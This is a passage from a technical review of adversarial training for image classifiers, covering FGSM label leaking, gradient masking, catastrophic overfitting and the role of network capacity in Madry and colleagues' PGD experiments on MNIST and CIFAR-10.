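For an image with y = +1, FGSM lowers u by 0.1 × 10 = 1 and moves t to −0.1, which lowers the score by another 0.1. But the second of the two extra units now switches on and adds 60 × 0.05 = 3. The attack therefore raises the margin by a net 1.9, and by symmetry it does the same when y = −1. An image misclassified with a margin of −0.5 now has a margin of +1.4, so the attack has corrected the mistake. If the attacker had used the classifier's incorrect prediction as the label, the margin would have fallen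 to −2.4. The label has therefore leaked in the sense that Kurakin and colleagues defined.

The classifier is still easy to fool. Take an image with a clean margin of +0.5:

| Attack | Change in margin | Resulting margin |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with ε = 0.1 | +1.9 | 2.4 (correct) |
| FGSM with ε = 0.05 | −0.55 | −0.05 (wrong) |
| Many small steps within ε = 0.1 | about −1.05 | about −0.55 (wrong) |
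| Worst perturbation within ε = 0.1 | −3.9 | −3.4 (wrong) |

A multi-step attack recomputes the gradient after each step, so it stops darkening the border once the response reverses at t = −0.05. The worst perturbation changes the border in the opposite direction from FGSM and makes the two extra units push the output toward the wrong class. These units improved the FGSM score but made the classifier more vulnerable, since the worst change without them would have been only −1.1.

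No linear classifier can benefit from the FGSM attack. If f(x) = v·x + c, FGSM lowers the margin of every image by ε‖v‖₁. This holds even if some of the weights in v are labelled "content" and others "detector", because their sum is still a single linear function. To benefit from the attack, the score must slope one way at the clean image and reverse direction within the perturbation budget, which requires a non-linear function. This takes extra capacity, though two extra units are enough in this example.

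### Leaking without true labels in training

A second group, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), found in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* that a network can show label leaking even if it has never trained on an attack that uses the true label. They used the 2016 recipe, with its least-likely-class attack, to train a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The network classified 92.3% of clean images correctly and 95.2% of FGSM images at ε = 16. Under repeated FGSM, its accuracy was 59.4% at ε = 2 and 9.2% at ε = 4.

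Na and colleagues concluded that label leaking is a natural result of single-step adversarial training. Using 20-layer networks and 128 test images, they measured the correlation between the loss gradients at each clean image and at its FGSM version, for different values of ε. In the network trained with the 2016 recipe, the average correlation became slightly negative for ε between about 1 and 3. Where it is negative, moving further in the original direction lowers the loss, so the attack starts to help the network. They also found that the gradients for FGSM images closely resembled those for least-likely-class images, which would explain how training on one attack could produce leaking under the other.

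The two explanations overlap, because in the toy classifier the reversal of the gradient recovers the label. Na and colleagues showed that training need not use the true label. The 2016 figures are tentative evidence of this too, since the network trained on steps towards a random class scored 76.5% under FGSM at ε = 8 and 76.4% on clean images. Na and colleagues' result does not contradict the advice on testing, because their network scored 90.7% under the least-likely-class attack at ε = 16, below its clean accuracy. The correlation is weaker evidence for the cause, because it was only slightly negative, varied widely between images, and came from a shallower network than the one that scored 95.2%.

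### The degenerate minimum

Tramèr and colleagues described a more general problem, which can occur without any impossible score. Single-step training replaces the worst perturbation in the adversarial training objective with the output of a single-step attack. For model families "with high expressive power", training can then reach a low loss by weakening the attack instead of making the network robust. In this solution, which they called a degenerate minimum, the attack fails to find the perturbations that cause a high loss:

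$$L\big(h(x_{\text{single-step}}),\,y\big) \;\ll\; \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(h(x'),\,y\big),$$

where h is the trained network. The training loss is as low as for a robust network, so it gives no warning. A degenerate minimum is a form of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead attacks although harmful perturbations still exist.

Their main evidence came from the adversarially trained Inception v3 of 2016. At ε = 16, it misclassified 26.6% of the single-step examples computed from its own gradients, but 36.3% of those computed from the gradients of Inception v4, a different network with standard training. An attack that uses the target's own gradients has more information and should do more damage, as it did against each of the three standard networks in the test.

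Memorising the kind of perturbation used in training could produce this pattern, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because adversarial training also made the attack itself weaker. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by using the perturbations against other networks. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the examples computed on a standard Inception v3 but only 31.1% of those computed on the adversarially trained one.

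On 1,000 test images, the single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on the standard Inception v3, and 7% on the adversarially trained one. After adversarial training, the average cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average size rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so it had not vanished, but it pointed in a less useful direction. Taking a random step before the gradient step fooled the adversarially trained network more often than taking two gradient steps, so its gradients near the original image were less useful than random directions.

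Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which generates some of the adversarial examples on other, fixed networks, so the network in training cannot weaken them by changing its own loss surface. For Inception v3, the highest error rate under a range of transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 34.0% or 33.4%, depending on the set of fixed networks, while the error rate on clean images rose from 22.0% to 23.6% or 24.2%. The loss reached by a single-step attack recovered to 13% or 18% of the loss reached by an iterative attack. The network remained about as vulnerable as before to iterative attacks that used its own gradients.

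### What this means for comparisons of network size

Label leaking and gradient masking can both inflate the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy used in the 2016 width experiment. Kurakin and colleagues noted that label leaking can push this ratio above 1, and their least-likely-class attack largely avoids that. Gradient masking can still raise the ratio to 1, so even a ratio of 1 under a single-step attack is weak evidence of robustness.

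Transferred examples provide a partial check of robustness because they are made without using the tested network's gradients. The figures below, from Tramèr and colleagues, are top-1 error rates at ε = 16 on single-step examples computed on Inception v4.

| | Inception v3 | Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 43.8% | 38.0% |
| Adversarial training | 36.3% | 31.0% |
| Reduction | 7.5 points | 7.0 points |

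Adversarial training reduced error on the transferred examples by nearly the same amount in both networks, whereas Inception v3 had appeared to gain far more when the single-step attack used each network's own gradients. Transferred examples are weaker and cause less error to begin with, so a proportional comparison is fairer. Adversarial training removed about 34% of the extra errors that the transferred attack caused in Inception v3 and about 39% in the larger network, which is at most a small sign that the larger network gains more.

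The same measurements do not show that the larger network masks its gradients more. The single-step attack reached 8% of the iterative attack's loss on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, compared with 7% on Inception v3. This comparison is inconclusive because it covers only two networks with different designs, but it does not support the idea that masking explains the whole size trend.

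### Catastrophic overfitting

By 2020 many researchers had concluded that FGSM was useless for training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that it could work if each attack started from a random point within the budget. They trained a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer residual network) on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and tested it using PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts, a much stronger attack than most earlier papers had used.

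| Training attack | Step size | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 8 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 8 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| FGSM from a random start | 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start | 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start | 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 16 | 70.93% | 40.38% |
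| PGD with 7 steps | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The better FGSM runs took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for seven-step PGD. In the failed runs, accuracy under PGD rose normally and then fell suddenly to zero, which Wong, Rice and Kolter called catastrophic overfitting. Early stopping preserved part of the robustness because the network had been robust before the collapse. The learning-rate schedule and the length of training also affected whether a run collapsed.

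An exact test on MNIST showed that masking did not explain the successful runs. For a small network with 16 and 32 filters in its two convolutional layers, a program checked every permitted perturbation at ε = 0.1 and proved that 96.8% of test images were safe after FGSM training with a random start, and 96.7% after PGD training. Tramèr and colleagues had also tried a random step in FGSM training on MNIST, but their network scored only 18.0% under PGD. Their random step moved every pixel by the same fixed amount, up or down, so the final perturbation could not reach most values within the budget.

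Wong, Rice and Kolter suspected that training has to cover this whole range of perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested the idea by forcing every pixel in PGD training to one end of its permitted range. Accuracy under PGD was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so covering the whole range was not essential.

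Their alternative explanation was that a random start makes the perturbation shorter on average. When the attack starts at a random point and takes a step of size α, and any value outside the budget moves back to the limit, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}.$$

With ε = 8, this gives 6.5 for a step of 8, 7.1 for a step of 10 and exactly 8 for a step of 16. FGSM from the original image also changes every value by 8. The two settings that collapsed in the table above are therefore the two with full-length perturbations. Shorter perturbations stay closer to the image, where the gradient predicts the loss more accurately. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by removing the randomness and reducing the FGSM step to 7. With early stopping, the resulting network reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD,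 compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for ordinary FGSM.

A random start raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from ε = 6 to ε = 9, but at ε = 10 accuracy under PGD was again zero. In one run at ε = 8, accuracy under PGD collapsed from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single step had been an almost perfect substitute for PGD. At the collapse, the gradients at an image and at random points near it stopped pointing in similar directions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the collapse in their experiments by adding a penalty, GradAlign, that keeps these gradients aligned.

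### Self-fitting and later explanations

The jump in FGSM accuracy resembles label leaking, and He, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the connection directly in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They gave each CIFAR-10 image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation for that label, and checked whether the network then predicted it. A network that ignored the perturbation would predict the random label 10% of the time, and a successful attack should lower that rate. After catastrophic overfitting, the rate rose to about 40% for a ResNet-18 trained with ε = 8 and to more than 90% with ε = 16. At ε = 16, the network's prediction depended mostly on the label used to compute the perturbation and very little on the image.

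He and colleagues called this self-fitting, because the network learns to recognise information that its own gradients put into the image. They also plotted the predicted probability of a label against the size of the perturbation computed from that label. The probability first fell, as it should under an attack, then rose as the step size approached ε. The toy classifier's score follows the same pattern.

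The decoding can depend on a very small part of the network. One collapsed ResNet-18 classified 75.9% of clean images and 99.3% of FGSM images correctly. Removing one of the 64 channels in its first layer cut FGSM accuracy to 13.0% but changed clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. In a network that had not collapsed, the same operation lowered FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points. When the collapsed network was trained further without the channel, it regained robustness to PGD for some epochs before collapsing again.

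Later work has looked for the decoded pattern. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025) reports that after a collapse, label information from some images also makes the network more likely to give the intended label for others. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compared the patterns to backdoor triggers, which are marks planted in training images so that a network associates them with a chosen class. They added a penalty that pushes each perturbation away from the average perturbation for its class. For a ResNet-18 at ε = 16, this raised final accuracy under ten-step PGD from 0% to 34.0%.

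This supports the idea that the shared patterns contribute to the collapse, but it does not prove that they start it, because gradient-based penalties also prevent it. The patterns may also be faint. Zhao and colleagues found that after a collapse, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely in their main features, whereas those of a stable network were easy to tell apart by class. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links the collapse to a different change, the loss of features that several classes share.

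None of this explains why a network loses robustness it has already gained. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a ResNet-18's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Pan then interpolated linearly between the averaged weights and the collapsed ones. Along this path, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but PGD accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its starting value. Gradient descent corrects a change in the weights only if the change raises the loss, so it did almost nothing to reverse this one.

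This account modifies the idea of the degenerate minimum. Tramèr and colleagues described two solutions that both have a low training loss, and Pan found no barrier between them and no clear drop in loss when moving from one to the other. However, this result covers only the period around the collapse. Pan also trained with heavy label smoothing, which keeps the loss fairly high even for correct answers and may hide part of the drop. The large rise in FGSM accuracy in other experiments suggests that decoding the label does eventually lower the loss.

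Pan also found that a few attack steps may not be enough to detect the problem. As accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed, accuracy under a three-step version with a step size of 2 rose to 86%. Gradient masking can therefore still distort a comparison of network sizes that uses a multi-step attack.

### Network size and the risk of collapse

If a network needs capacity to decode the label, larger networks might collapse sooner. He et al. repeated their experiment with WRN-28-10, which has about three times as many parameters as ResNet-18.

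| Training budget | Collapse in ResNet-18 | Collapse in WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 8 | Epoch 23 | Epoch 15 |
| ε = 16 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 4 |

The larger network collapsed earlier at both budgets. These appear to be single runs, and He and colleagues chose settings that made a collapse likely, including training without weight decay, a common regulariser that keeps weights small. The two networks differ in depth and layout as well as width. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2024) likewise describes the problem as worse for models with many parameters and for complex tasks.

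Catastrophic overfitting does not require a large network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters, and showed that a single filter can make a network strongly non-linear around an image. Extra capacity may make it happen sooner, but almost any non-linear network has enough capacity for it to occur. A larger network therefore does not fix the failure of single-step training and may make it worse.

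Changes to the training method have helped much more. *SORA* (2026) groups many of the remedies by strategy, such as adding randomness or adapting step sizes during training. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 8 points. The table below gives accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, as listed by Pan. Each run kept the weights that did best on held-out images, which partly protects the scores of methods that collapse.

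| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.1% |
| PGD | 44.3% |
| Single-step training with Pan's extra loss terms and weight resets | 50.5% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% |

Changing the recipe alone raised robust accuracy by 13 points with the network size unchanged. Single-step training on ImageNet also improved without a larger network. Wong, Rice and Kolter used FGSM with a random start to train ResNet-50, which is about the same size as Inception v3. At ε = 4 it reached 30.2% under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 7.5% for the 2016 network under a weaker attack. Their recipe also differed from the 2016 one in using a single perturbation budget and no clean images, so the random start does not account for the whole difference.

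## Projected-gradient training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 2017

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on iterative attacks without making them robust, and guessed that much larger models might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues used smaller images and a PGD attack with a random start, and their networks did become robust. They also trained networks of several sizes, and the claim that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify clean images comes largely from those experiments.

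The MNIST experiments used a simple convolutional network. Its smallest version had 2 filters in the first convolutional layer, 4 in the second, and 64 units in a fully connected hidden layer, where every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Each larger version doubled all three numbers, up to 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units. The largest network had about 250 times as many weights as the smallest. The perturbation budget was ε = 0.3.

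The CIFAR-10 experiments compared only two networks, a residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide and about a hundred times as many weights. The perturbation budget was ε = 8. Every network was trained separately on clean images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples. Adversarial training used only attacked images, whereas the 2016 method had mixed them with clean ones.

### Points and squares

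Mądry and colleagues used a drawing to explain why they expected robust classifiers to need more capacity. In it, a straight line easily separates points of two classes on a plane. Around each point is a square containing every position an attacker can reach by changing each coordinate by at most ε. The line cuts through some of the squares, and the parts on the wrong side contain adversarial examples. A boundary that avoids every square has to bend. For an MNIST image, the square becomes a cube in 784 dimensions with sides of length 0.6.

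*Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Kim and Wang, 2022) gives a similar numerical example. One class has two clusters, centred at (1, 7) and (1, −7), and the other has one, centred at (−1, 0). The clusters are tight, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an attacker can move any point by up to 1.6 in any direction.

- The vertical line through 0 classifies almost every clean point correctly. But it passes only 1 unit from the centre of each cluster, so the attacker can push 99.8% of the points across it. No other straight line separates all three clusters by a wider margin.
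- A tilted line can stay about 3.6 units from the upper cluster and from the middle one, which makes both safe. It puts the whole lower cluster on the wrong side.
- A curved boundary can keep a safe distance from all three clusters.

A linear model therefore cannot achieve both clean accuracy and robustness on these data, but a more flexible model can. When Kim and Wang trained a linear model adversarially on the data, its boundary kept switching between the two kinds of line without settling on either.

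Neither example shows that real images are arranged in this way. If the classes lie far enough apart, a simple boundary can also be robust. Later work proved lower bounds on network size, but in 2017 the case for extra capacity depended on the experiments.

### The five observations

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. The last column is the average loss on the training images, which were clean for standard training and attacked for the other two kinds.

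| Training | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Narrow | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
| Standard | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| FGSM | Narrow | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |
| PGD | Narrow | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

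From these results and the MNIST ones, Mądry and colleagues made five observations:

1. Larger networks resist single-step attacks better even with standard training, especially at small budgets.
2. FGSM training at a large budget gives no robustness to PGD.
3. PGD training can reduce a small network to giving the same answer for every image.
4. The loss on PGD training examples falls as capacity rises.
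5. Adversarial examples transfer less well between networks when the networks are larger or the training attack is stronger.

Increasing network size helped only modestly under standard training. On CIFAR-10, making the network ten times wider raised FGSM accuracy by 5.2 points, but the network still had almost no robustness to PGD.

FGSM training produced label leaking, and both networks scored higher on FGSM images than on clean ones, by 3.5 points in the narrow network and 4.8 in the wide one. Extra width therefore slightly raised the misleading score but did not improve accuracy under PGD. Mądry and colleagues noted that at small perturbation budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, which makes FGSM training reasonable.

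Greater width did not consistently protect networks against transferred attacks. In one test, Mądry and colleagues trained two copies of each network from different starting weights and attacked one copy with seven-step PGD examples computed on the other. After PGD training, the narrow network classified 57.7% of these images correctly and the wide one 64.2%. But the wide network also had higher clean accuracy, which the attack lowered by 23.1 points, compared with 21.7 for the narrow network. With standard training, the wide network classified 0.0% of the transferred examples correctly, compared with 6.6% for the narrow one.

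The observation is better supported when both networks are tested on examples from the same source. On examples from a narrow PGD-trained network, another narrow one had 57.7% accuracy and the wide one had 72.1%, a larger gap than on clean images. However, the wide network also had the advantage of differing in design from the source.

### The collapse of small networks

A small MNIST network learned to classify clean digits under standard training, but under PGD training it ended up predicting one fixed class. Mądry and colleagues attributed this to the network's small capacity, which meant it could gain any robustness only by losing accuracy on clean digits.

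The loss function makes such a sacrifice possible. A network that ignores the image and gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 10% has a loss of

$$-\ln(0.1) = \ln 10 \approx 2.30$$

on every image. No attack can raise this loss, because the output does not depend on the input. If a network cannot get its average worst-case loss below 2.30, the training objective favours the constant guess.

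A fairly robust network can still have a higher average loss than the constant guess. Suppose it withstands every attack on 60% of the images, with a loss of 0.1 on each. On the other 40%, an attacker can reduce the probability of the correct class to 0.1%, which gives a loss of 6.9. The average is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 6.9 ≈ 2.8, so the constant guess has the lower loss even though it is only 10% accurate.

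The network in this example would beat the constant guess if it were less confident. Even a network that withstands attacks on only 20% of the images could in principle do so by giving its chosen class a probability of 20% and sharing the remaining 80% equally among the other nine, for an average worst-case loss of about 2.26. A collapse to a constant answer can therefore mean either that the network has too little capacity for even this much robustness, or that suitable weights exist but training failed to find them.

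Kim and Wang provided evidence on which of these happens. They trained a series of MNIST networks, again at ε = 0.3. The three smallest had the following sizes:

| Filters in the two layers | Hidden units | Clean accuracy, standard training | Ordinary PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 32 | About 95% | Collapsed |
| 2 and 4 | 64 | About 97% | Collapsed |
| 4 and 8 | 128 | Over 99% | Collapsed |

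The 2017 experiments started from the network in the middle row. The network in the last row supports the capacity claim most directly, because it was large enough for excellent clean accuracy but still collapsed under PGD training.

Kim and Wang then changed the training objective. Their attack stops when the next step would push the probability of the correct class below a threshold c, and it does not change images that the network already misclassifies. An attacked image can then add at most −ln c to the loss. This limit is 0.36 for c = 0.7. For c = 0.1 it is 2.30, the same as the loss of a constant guess. In the example above, a threshold of 0.7 would lower the average loss from 2.8 to about 0.2, far below the loss of a constant guess.

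The researchers tested ten values of the threshold c, between 0 and 0.9, on MNIST networks of different sizes. Only the smallest network with c = 0 collapsed to predicting a single digit. At c = 0 the attack runs to its full length, so the method differs from ordinary PGD training only in that misclassified images stay clean. That change alone kept the networks with 2 and 4 filters and with 4 and 8 filters from collapsing, probably because a network that always predicts one digit misclassifies the other nine. About nine-tenths of its training images would then stay clean, and training on them would move it away from predicting a single digit.

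So the starting network of 2017 had enough capacity to avoid collapsing to a constant answer. But avoiding this collapse is much easier than being robust, as Kim and Wang found with two tiny CIFAR-10 networks. Both had two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, which were a quarter as wide in the smaller network as in the larger one. The test used 1,000 images and a 100-step PGD attack with five restarts at ε = 8.

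| Training | Smaller network, clean | Smaller network, PGD | Larger network, clean | Larger network, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% |
| Changed objective, c = 0.7 | 67.4% | 0.7% | 72.1% | 4.7% |
| Changed objective, c = 0.5 | 64.1% | 6.9% | 70.2% | 11.2% |
| Changed objective, c = 0.1 | 57.9% | 25.9% | 61.5% | 27.6% |
| Ordinary PGD training | Collapsed | Collapsed | 49.1% | 31.5% |

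Ordinary PGD training of the smaller network collapsed at all three learning rates tested. The same network reached 25.9% accuracy under PGD attack when trained with the changed objective, well above the 10% of a constant guess, so it had the capacity for some robustness that ordinary training did not achieve. However, the changed objective did not make up for a lack of capacity. Both tiny networks remained far below the 43.7% that the narrow residual network reached in 2017, and ordinary PGD training gave the highest robust accuracy where it worked.

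Capacity also makes no difference if the attack budget is too large. Kim and Wang pointed out that once an attacker can move images across the true boundary between classes, giving every image the same label can be close to the most robust strategy for a network of any size. This happens on MNIST at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.3, larger networks trained successfully, so the budget alone did not cause the collapse.

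### Fitting the training images and classifying new ones

The CIFAR-10 networks allow a direct test of whether greater size helps adversarial training more than standard training. The gains below, in percentage points, come from the main results and a seven-step PGD test that Mądry and colleagues reported in an appendix.

| Test images | Gain from tenfold width, standard training | Gain from tenfold width, PGD training |
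|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| FGSM | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 2.7 | 2.1 |

Widening the network raised accuracy on clean images much more with PGD training than with standard training, but the gain was no larger with PGD training under any of the three attacks. Even the difference on clean images is small when measured as the share of errors removed, which was 38% with PGD training and 34% with standard training.

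The gain of 2.1 points in robust accuracy is also small compared with the uncertainty. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a 95% sampling margin of about ±1 point, and Mądry and colleagues reported no repeated runs that would show the variation between trainings. The wide network looks slightly worse by the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy, the measure used in the 2016 width experiment (0.52 compared with 0.55).

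With standard training, both the narrow and the wide network fitted their training images almost perfectly. With PGD training, the narrow network's training loss was 1.11, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 33% for the correct class. The wide network's was 0.0218, or about 98%. The narrow network therefore had plenty of capacity to fit the clean training images but too little to fit the attacked ones. This is the best evidence in the 2017 experiments that adversarial training requires more capacity than standard training.

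Most of this improvement did not carry over to new images. With an average training loss of 0.0218, the wide network reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images but only 45.8% on attacked test images. The fiftyfold reduction in training loss raised robust test accuracy by about two percentage points.

Mądry and colleagues expected better results from networks with even more capacity. But the wide network had already fitted the adversarial versions of its training images, so any further improvement would have to come from better generalisation to new images. That might require a larger network, more data or a different training method.

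The small gain in robust accuracy also depends on the training objective. Kim and Wang trained a 32-layer residual network and a wide 34-layer one with their modified objective, using c = 0.7. The wide network had 104 times as many parameters, nearly the same size difference as in 2017. They tested on 1,000 images with 100-step PGD and five restarts.

| Experiment | Small, clean | Small, PGD | Large, clean | Large, PGD |
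|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, ordinary PGD training | 79.4% | 43.7% | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Kim and Wang, changed objective | 88.3% | 29.5% | 91.3% | 49.4% |

In the 2017 experiment, making the network larger mainly improved clean accuracy. With the changed objective, it raised clean accuracy by only 3 points and robust accuracy by about 20. The training schedules and tests differed, so the numbers are not strictly comparable across rows. A plausible explanation is that a small network has to trade clean accuracy against robustness, and extra capacity relaxes the trade-off. The small network would give up clean accuracy under ordinary PGD training and robustness under the changed objective, and whichever it gave up would improve most as the network grew. If so, the 2.1-point gain understates how much capacity helped the 2017 networks.

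### The final networks and the strength of the tests

For their main results, Mądry and colleagues used the largest size in the MNIST series, with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 hidden units. With standard training, this network classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly and 6.4% of FGSM examples. After PGD training, its accuracy at ε = 0.3 depended on how hard they attacked it:

| Attack on the PGD-trained MNIST network | Accuracy |
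|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

The wide CIFAR-10 network was 56.1% accurate under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. It was 46.8% accurate under a 30-step attack with a different loss function, which directly compares the scores of the correct and incorrect classes.

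These tests were much stronger than those of 2016, and the results did not show the warning signs of gradient masking that had appeared after single-step training. Accuracy fell as attacks took more steps, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 declined smoothly as the perturbation budget grew. Examples made with an independently trained copy of the network reduced accuracy less than examples made with the network's own gradients. Accuracy was 64.2% on the copy's seven-step PGD examples.

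Mądry and colleagues checked whether PGD was missing perturbations with much higher loss. They took five images from each dataset and started the attack from 100,000 random points near each image. The runs ended at many different perturbations, typically at angles of nearly 90° to one another, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find significantly higher losses than PGD. The check covered few images, and on MNIST twenty restarts still lowered accuracy by more than two points, so 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 remain upper bounds on true robust accuracy.

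Later training recipes improved CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack without wider networks. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 in *Fast is better than free* reached 50.7% on a harder test, although it is less than a third the size of the wide network from 2017. It was trained in a short run with a learning rate that rose and then fell once. Kim and Wang tested two 34-layer networks, each ten times the standard width, that other groups had trained with the modified adversarial losses TRADES and MART. Under 100-step PGD with five restarts, the networks scored 55.4% and 55.8%. They are about as large as the wide network from 2017 but scored roughly ten points higher on a stronger test, compared with the 2.1 points gained in 2017 by multiplying the number of weights by a hundred.

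### Thresholding on MNIST

The high robust accuracy on MNIST is due in large part to a peculiarity of the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues found that in an average MNIST image, more than 80% of the pixels are exactly black or white, and only 6% have values between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification would remove an attacker's changes to all but about 47 of the 784 pixels, because an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can change the rounded value only of pixels between 0.2 and 0.8.

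An ordinary convolutional network with this rounding step and no adversarial training had an error of at most 11.4% under a repeated FGSM attack that used the network's own weights. Its accuracy was therefore at least 88.6%, close to the 89.3% of the PGD-trained network.

The PGD-trained network had learned something similar. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Each of these filters computes max(0, αx − β) for every pixel value x, where α and β are constants, so its output is zero for pixels below a threshold. Slightly brightening a black pixel therefore has no effect on the rest of the network. This fits the sharp drop in the network's accuracy when ε rose just above the 0.3 used in training.

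The function itself needs very little capacity. Two filters of this kind are enough to protect every pure black or white pixel completely:

$$z(x) = 2.5\max(0,\,x-0.3) - 2.5\max(0,\,x-0.7).$$

Thresholding still maps a black pixel to 0 if an attacker raises it to as much as 0.3, and a white pixel to 1 if an attacker lowers it to as little as 0.7. The smallest network of 2017 had two filters in its first layer. If it had used both for thresholding, it would have had none left in that layer to detect edges. This may be one reason why small networks struggled, and it suggests that they needed a few extra filters rather than a generally more complicated decision boundary.

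Two things complicate this explanation. Mądry and colleagues tried to build the learned features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack made it misclassify every test image. They also copied features such as sparse weights in later layers, so their experiment tested more than rounding the pixels. The attack on the rounded network may also have been too weak, because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which can make a gradient-based attack less effective. The true error could therefore be higher than 11.4%.

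Gradient masking affects the PGD-trained network when the limit applies to the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. Under this limit, PGD found almost no adversarial examples, even at sizes large enough to change which digit a person would see. An attack that does not use gradients showed that the network was much more fragile. Mądry and colleagues suggested that the learned thresholds mask the gradient that PGD relies on.

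The robustness of both networks was also narrow. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20°, the rounded network and the PGD-trained one each misclassified fewer than 5% of them. Applying the repeated FGSM attack to the rotated digits lowered both networks' accuracy to 65%. Flipping five random pixels as well lowered it below 50%.

A much smaller network can match the 2017 result on MNIST. *Fast is better than free* applied 40-step PGD training to a network with 16 and 32 filters and 100 hidden units, which has about a twentieth as many weights as the final 2017 network. It classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly and 89.9% under PGD at ε = 0.3 with 50 steps and ten restarts. The 2017 network scored 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 restarts and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts, so the two appear about equally robust, though the tests differed slightly.

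Ordinary PGD training therefore starts to work on MNIST at a network size well below the one used in 2017. The largest network that collapsed for Kim and Wang had more hidden units than this successful one, 128 compared with 100, but only 4 and 8 filters. The difference in outcome must come from the number of filters or from the training recipe, in which Kim and Wang used ten larger attack steps instead of forty small ones.

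## Residual networks of up to 638 layers on ImageNet, 2018 to 2020

By 2017, PGD training worked on handwritten digits and 32-by-32-pixel photographs, but nobody had made it work on ImageNet. Researchers at Google, Facebook and Johns Hopkins University took up the problem in 2018. Their work led to the most direct test of depth at this scale, a comparison of five residual networks with 152 to 638 layers.

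### Adversarial logit pairing

The first attempt failed. Kannan and colleagues' Inception v3, trained on a mixture of clean images and PGD examples, had only 3.9% accuracy under attack, so they added a term to the loss. A classifier's logits are the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities, and adversarial logit pairing penalises any difference between the logits for a clean image and those for its attacked version:

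$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\lVert f(x_i) - f(x_i^{\text{adv}})\big\rVert^2 .$$

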